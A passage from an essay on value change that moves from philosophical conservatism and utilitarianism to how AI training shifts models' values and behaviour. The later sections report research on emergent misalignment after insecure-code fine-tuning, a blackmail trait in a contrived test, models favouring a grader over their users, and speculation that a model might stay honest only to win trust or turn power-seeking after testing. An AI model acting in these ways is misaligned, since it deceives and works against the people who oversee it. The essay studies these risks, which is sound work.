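Stable values also help people make plans and promises. Few people would train for seven years as a doctor if they expected to lose interest in medicine after five, and few would lend money to a man whose principles changed every month. But settled values can bring these advantages even when the values are bad. Criminals, for example, also need partners they can rely on. Nebel draws on a distinction of Derek Parfit's. A preference can be good for someone to have even if what she prefers is not good, just as a belief can be comforting without being any more likely to be true.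 The benefits of a stable character therefore give her a reason to want to keep her values, but don't show that those values are right.

Plans and promises don't even clearly favour small changes. A man who promises to look after a friend's children must remain reliable, but he could change his mind about politics, religion and money and still keep his promise. And one large change that everyone knows about may upset fewer plans than a small one every year. In 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night, and a gradual switch would have been much worse.

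### Keeping valuable things

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a different kind of conservatism. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) describes it as a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even if we could replace it with something better. For example, it would be wrong to destroy a good painting to make a slightly better one. Cohen gave three reasons: we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, we can value it for its connection with us, and we have to accept some things as given, because not everything can or should be under our control.

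Nebel illustrates the first idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Even if the new children were as good as the old ones, Job would have reason to regret the exchange. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that had to move to make way for a mine. Planners offered scores of designs for the new town, and the people chose one much like the old town's winding layout. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute the choice to status quo bias, because a layout that grew up over centuries is probably inefficient. But the people may have been keeping what they could of a place they loved.

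If Cohen is right, a preference for the status quo can be rational, and Nebel uses this to give a partial answer to the reversal test. A critic of enhancement can say that a change in either direction would damage existing ways of life that are worth keeping, without believing that our present level of intelligence is the best one. Nebel adds that this reason may not outweigh the case for greater intelligence. The poisoned water case suggests that it is rather weak. By the time the poison began to disappear, people would have built their lives around their present abilities, so on this view they would have some reason to add more poison, but hardly anyone feels even slightly tempted to do so.

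Philosophers disagree about why existing things should have this advantage. O'Brien (2022), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that Cohen's examples don't support his principle over more ordinary views, and offers a purer example. It compares a history in which a valuable thing has always existed and then perishes with a second history in which the thing comes into existence at that same moment and lasts forever. O'Brien thinks anyone who prefers the second history may share Cohen's attitude. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers the view that we should preserve some things for their own sake, because it is good for them to survive.

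In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) finds these ideas too abstract to explain something that almost everyone feels. He starts from the fact that people become attached to what they know well and are hurt by losing it. Cohen was fond of an old pencil eraser he didn't think especially valuable. Attachment also explains why we might want to restore a college that someone has just ruined, and why this wish fades as we get used to its replacement. It can even extend to things that have never existed. If a woman has spent years designing her dream house, it would be better to build her that house than a slightly finer one she had never imagined.

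Quigley acknowledges that this explanation does not by itself justify the bias, since people might do better to train themselves out of their attachments. He argues that they should not, because someone who is always looking for improvements is likely to be unhappy, and may lead a worse life than someone content with what she has. He thinks the bias should be moderate, however. A reasonable conservative might value a familiar thing at 1.2 times its real worth, and so exchange it only for something more than 20 per cent better, but valuing it at three times its real worth would be indefensible.

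Value conservatism does not by itself support keeping one's values, because it is about preserving the things people value rather than the values themselves. A property developer who has wanted for forty years to replace old buildings with taller ones has stable values but has preserved nothing. If he came to love the old buildings, he would become a value conservative by changing his values a great deal.

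Cohen's principle protects only existing things that are really valuable. A value might itself be such a thing, like a family's tradition of hospitality, and Nebel does apply the principle to practices and traditions. But a person who wonders whether to give up a value usually doubts that it is good, and she has to settle that doubt before she can appeal to the principle. Quigley allows that people can also become attached to bad things, such as an unjust law, and that losing them hurts even when justice requires it. He counts the pain as a real harm but still thinks the attachment is a mistake.

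A referee suggested to Quigley that conservatives might want to conserve their own conservatism, as one more valuable thing they have. Quigley thought this went too far. His reasons for being conservative concern contentment and are not themselves conservative, and he pointed out that people often have grounds to change how conservative they are.

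## Folding many values into one: utilitarianism and trained AI models

People sometimes revise their values when no conflict or discovery forces them to, because they want a few principles that cover everything. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes this as learning to treat old values as examples or special cases of a simpler, broader value.

Ngo compares folding many values into one with progress in science. Physicists now treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists explain most animal behaviour by traits that helped animals reproduce. A scientist who wants a general theory has to balance simplicity, one of Quine and Ullian's virtues, against fit with the data. Similarly, Ngo argues, someone who wants a general value balances simplicity against keeping her existing values and goals, which he calls conservatism. Her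 old values therefore serve as her data, and if some of them are mistaken, she will fit the new value to the mistakes.

### What utilitarianism unifies and what it overturns

Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most welfare, counting everyone's equally. Utilitarians start with much the same moral feelings as other people. Two cases show what they gain and lose by replacing these with a single principle.

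Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way she finds an injured cyclist with nobody else to help him. She believes that people should keep their promises and help the injured, but neither rule tells her what to do when she can't follow both. Nearly everyone thinks she should stop. A utilitarian can explain why she should, and why both rules are usually right. People suffer if nobody helps them, and broken promises disappoint people and make it hard to plan. The utilitarian can also say what would change if the cyclist had only grazed his knee and the friend were waiting for a lift to hospital. One value replaces two rules and their exceptions, and it gives the answers people already accepted.

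Suppose a dying man gives the same woman £20,000 in cash, and she promises to pass it on to his golf club. Nobody else knows about the money. After his death she realises that a clinic could use it to save several children from malaria. Breaking the promise can't disappoint him now, and if she can keep the secret, it won't make anyone less trusting. A utilitarian should give the money to the clinic. Many people think this would wrong the dead man, even if they agree it would do more good. Unlike in the lunch case, they have to decide whether promises matter in themselves or only for their effects. By similar reasoning, a utilitarian surgeon in the Transplant case should kill one patient to save five if nobody would ever find out.

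It is hard to say how much someone changes when she becomes a utilitarian. Her everyday conduct may hardly change because, as Ngo points out, utilitarians don't calculate the effects of every act. They usually follow rules, such as honesty, that tend to have good results. But she now values honesty only as a means, and Ngo imagines a person who once valued it for its own sake and now lies whenever lying is useful. He thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

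Other people give up less when they unify their values, keeping most of their earlier judgements. Someone who cares about her family and neighbours may come to care about strangers, and someone with a dozen separate worries about polluted rivers and felled forests may become an environmentalist. Ngo also notes that people rarely try to systematise their taste in food, so the wish for unity seems stronger in morality than elsewhere.

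Pressure to simplify can also lead an agent to drop a value that conflicts with nothing. Suppose someone has ten values and finds that nine of them are special cases of a single broader value. The tenth now makes up half of her list, and Ngo suggests that an agent under pressure to simplify might drop it for that reason alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this one omission could be disastrous in a powerful optimiser.

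One reader of Ngo's essay asked why anyone would fold their values together. A woman who loves Alice and Bob may support economic growth because it will help them both, but this gives her no reason to love the economy instead. The general aim is a shortcut, and if she starts to value it for itself, she has forgotten why she adopted it. Ngo replied that the old values are often too vague to keep as they are. Someone who thinks lying is wrong may not have decided what counts as a lie, or what to do when the truth would be cruel. A general value settles such questions, just as Darwin's theory gave a clear meaning to the vague idea that animals are well fitted to their surroundings.

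Another reader thought she could settle these questions one at a time by adding special cases. As chess players gain experience, their rules become more detailed and full of exceptions, and nobody thinks they are getting worse. This is a good defence of untidy values, since an exception can reflect something a person has learned. But as a third reader noted, chess players all want to win, so they can tell which exceptions are improvements. Utilitarians and their opponents disagree partly about whether morality has a single aim like that.

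### Should a theory fit our judgements?

If we feel sure that the woman should give the money to the golf club, we could treat this as evidence against utilitarianism. Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, thinks this is often a mistake. He had suspected since 1974 that many such verdicts were relics of old religions and customs. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005) he added that a scientific theory has to account for what we observe, but a moral theory isn't meant to explain why people make the judgements they do, so the best moral theory could conflict with most of those judgements. Fitting a theory to existing judgements also protects prejudice. A Jamaican planter in 1780 could have adjusted his principles and verdicts until they agreed perfectly, and ended up with a more consistent defence of slavery. The American philosopher Richard Brandt made the related objection in 1979 that beliefs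 don't become justified by fitting together unless some of them were credible to begin with.

Singer's best-known example is about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people would switch it to another track, where it would kill one person, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when those people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer suggested that we evolved a strong reaction to pushing someone to their death because our ancestors could kill that way, but not to switching a trolley, which became possible only recently. He saw no reason why that difference should matter morally.

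However, Singer needs judgements too. His argument for giving to famine relief starts from our certainty that we should save a child drowning in a shallow pond. In the trolley case, he needs the judgement that five deaths are worse than one. He regards this as an insight of reason rather than a product of evolution, but concern for other people's lives has an evolutionary history too, so he has to explain why that history discredits one judgement and not the other. Without any judgements to test moral theories against, we couldn't use simplicity to choose between them either. "Produce as much suffering as possible" is as simple a principle as "produce as much welfare as possible", and we reject the first because we already think suffering is bad.

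Singer's opponents can accept much of his evidence. Norman Daniels recommended a broad form of reflective equilibrium, in which people also consider what psychology and history tell them about their judgements. The woman with the £20,000 might find that she has been picturing the dead man watching her. If she doesn't believe in an afterlife, she should trust her feeling less. If the feeling remains after she has considered this, it counts somewhat against utilitarianism. Singer's objection is strongest against someone who refuses to examine where her judgements came from and protects them all because they are hers.

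### What Ngo expected of trained models

Ngo was mostly interested in whether AI systems would change in a similar way. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers usually train it by gradient descent, which means measuring how far its outputs are from what they want, adjusting all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating.

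In 2023 Ngo expected future systems to first learn a mixture of values, such as obedience, honesty, curiosity and appearing trustworthy, that would mostly make them behave acceptably. He worried that they would later fold these values into something simpler and more dangerous. For example, a system that valued curiosity, access to new tools and a stock of resources might come to value power over the world, which covers all three. He acknowledged that this was very speculative and that some such changes could be beneficial.

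He suggested several sources of conservatism. Gradient descent moves by small steps, so by default a network's values should change slowly. Earlier layers can be harder to alter than later ones, which might protect any values stored in the earlier layers. Developers might also build in conservatism, because a model whose central parts kept shifting would be unreliable. But small steps can still add up to a large change, as they did for Gandhi.

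Neural networks tend to find simple solutions that work on new examples, and developers often strengthen this tendency by penalising large weights. A system rewarded for explaining its intentions before it acts might also come to favour intentions that are quick to explain. On balance, Ngo expected early AI systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains have less room and less data, which puts them under more pressure to simplify.

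Ngo doubted that we could measure the change in a model's values by how far its weights have moved. His reason was that a model could keep nearly all its goals while changing which are ends and which are means. It might at first be honest because it values honesty, and later because honesty wins people's trust. The difference could matter enormously once the model had enough power to do without that trust. He would have preferred a measure based on the network's circuits that produce each output.

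### How far training moves a model

Researchers have since tested some measures of change, though on skills rather than values. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a trained model something new. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, it tries its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The researchers taught a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and they taught a robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated abilities, such as programming and general knowledge. When both methods taught the new task equally well, reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost intact, while fine-tuning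 damaged them, most severely after training in mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller example. They trained a network to recognise pictures of clothes and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. When it saw an even digit, any even number counted as a correct answer. They then checked how well various measures of change predicted how much the network had forgotten about clothes.

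| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new answers from the old | 96% |
| The same divergence with old and new exchanged | 93% |
| Total variation between old and new answers | 80% |
| Change in weights, adjusted for their importance to the old task | 58% |
| Change in the network's internal activity | 52–55% |
| Total change in weights | 34% |

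The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence that de Blanc used to compare the two corridors, applied here to the probabilities that the old and new networks give to each answer on the new task. In the language models it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the weights was a poor predictor, as Ngo had suspected it would be for values. Some networks forgot little after a large change in their weights, while others forgot a lot after a small one.

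A made-up case shows why reinforcement learning tends to produce a small divergence. Suppose that a network, given a handwritten 4, assigns a probability of 0.3 to the answer 4, 0.1 to 8 and 0.6 to 9, and must now learn to give an even answer. A teacher could train it to reply 8 every time. If it instead samples its own answers and keeps only the even ones, it will reply 4 three-quarters of the time and 8 the rest of the time, because 4 was already three times as likely as 8. The divergence between its new answers and its old ones is then ln 2.5, or about 0.92, compared with ln 10, or about 2.30, if it always replies 8. This is the smallest divergence possible if it gives only even answers. The calculation is the same as Bayesian conditioning on the answer being even.

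Shenfeld and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers converges on the closest solution available to the model. (The proof measures divergence in the direction that came second in the table.) They also showed that the training method affects forgetting only through the solution it reaches. When they worked out the closest solution to the digit task and used it to write the answers for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot even less than after reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning follows something like Quine's maxim, even though it doesn't explicitly reward small changes. Of the many changes that would meet the new demand, it tends to find one that disturbs the model's existing answers little.

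These were fairly small models, and nobody yet knows why a larger divergence on one task damages performance on others. The measure would also fail to detect the change Ngo feared most. If a model stopped valuing honesty and stayed honest only to win trust, its answers would be the same as before and the divergence would be zero. The distances between reward functions would also fail to detect this change.

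### Training on one subject, effects on others

A developer might also call an edit small because it concerns only one subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code but also began to give toxic and harmful replies to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

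They found no such effect in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that was presented as educational. The educational examples also contained security flaws, so flawed code is evidently not enough to cause the effect. It seems to matter what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it.

This fits the persona selection model, one of several possible explanations that *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists for unexpected effects of fine-tuning. According to this theory, training moves a model towards the sort of assistant likely to give the answers in the training data. An assistant that slips dangerous flaws into a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways too, whereas one that writes them for a computer security class is probably just a good teacher. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*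 suggests another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training, but this doesn't by itself explain why the educational examples did so little damage.

Training the models on one kind of answer changed many others. The cook who visited a factory farm had the opposite problem, since she never applied her lesson about meat to the hens. In both cases, the number of choices someone set out to change poorly predicted how far the change would spread.

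Good conduct can spread as well. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to teach models beneficial traits, and that their scores improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas covered in training. The improvements also persisted under adversarial pressure. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) found the same pattern in an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, after only 100 steps of training. They got much weaker results with other models, and suspected that their training data were not good enough and that newer models had less room to improve. So developers can't rely on good traits to spread just because bad ones have.

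People also cannot predict the side effects well. One research group fine-tuned models to show either more or less of each of 24 tendencies, and measured the effect of each change on all 24. It invited outsiders to forecast the results before publishing them. The blogger megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, reports the scores on a scale where 0 is no better than chance. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect theory could have scored only about 0.85. The winning entrant, who used the name Quine, scored 0.36, or 0.28 if the entry's many blanks counted as predictions of no effect. A forecast based on human psychology scored 0.30. A developer who relied on the best of these theories would have some idea of what else an edit might change, but would often be wrong.

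Removing a tendency can be just as hard. Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind studied three traits in a fine-tuned version of the company's Gemini model: expressing negative emotion, getting confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They report that deleting the training examples that show a trait, the obvious repair, often works surprisingly badly. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove the blackmail or the date confusion, but having a different model write the answers did. The traits resemble a belief that follows from several others, except that a believer can at least try to list her reasons, whereas Engels and Nanda could not tell which features of the remaining examples preserved the traits.

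Developers can change a model's conduct without changing its weights by giving it written instructions. *Character training side effects* compares models trained to have a certain character with models instructed to have it. The instructions had a similar effect to the training, with somewhat stronger side effects on other traits. Measuring change by the distance between weights would miss these effects, because instructing a model leaves its weights the same.

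### Why varied training might favour one aim

Shenfeld and colleagues taught their models one task at a time, but companies train their leading models on many different tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during such training. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that training puts on each trait, and tests it on several training methods. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what will earn reward and doing that.

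An example shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a model starts with a separate trick for each kind of task, each with a strength of 100, and a general habit of looking for whatever earns reward, with a strength of 1. Each round of training doubles the strength of everything that would have succeeded in it. After eight rounds on one kind of task, the trick for that task has a strength of 25,600 and the general habit 256, so the trick is still a hundred times stronger. If the eight rounds instead cover eight different kinds of task, each trick doubles only once, to 200, while the general habit again reaches 256. The habit is then stronger than any of the tricks, after the same amount of training.

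*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to win. The boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so every tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking is at the start multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

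If this is right, one aim can replace many without anything like the trade-off Ngo described. The general habit displaces the tricks because every kind of task strengthens it, not because it is simpler than they are or preserves what was good about them.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried a similar experiment on published versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This suggests that the effect may depend on the model or on how its developers trained it, though one failure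 with a different model doesn't refute the original result.

Training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to reward or discourage. Suppose a model can finish a programming task in a cheerful or a distressed manner, and both earn the same reward. In Shenfeld and colleagues' idealised case, the two manners would keep their old proportions, as the answers 4 and 8 did. But in the simulations from *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the manner that starts out more common can become even more so, because the model practises it more often. A developer who checks only whether the tasks get done would not notice the change.

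### Whether the models have values

In the insecure-code experiment, training models on one subject changed what they did in others. The models may have acquired a general aim of doing harm, but they may instead have been imitating a malicious character or have lost some restraint. Any of these would lead to toxic replies, so the results don't establish that the models acquired bad values.

Many researchers choose their words with this in mind. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" for certain features inside a network that shape its output, without claiming that models have felt desires or human-like intentions. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) thinks the current vocabulary is probably holding the science back. He prefers the term "cognitive patterns" for computations inside a model that influence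 its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. Researchers can then ask whether an edit strengthened a pattern, and in which situations, without first deciding whether the pattern is a value.

Ngo's worry remains even if we avoid the word "values". He compared a model to a politician who promises to govern well but doesn't seriously consider what she wants to do with power until she has won the election. Voters could learn little about what she will do, even by watching her campaign closely, because she hasn't decided yet. A model might likewise fold its values together only when it meets a situation unlike anything in its training, after its developers have finished testing it.
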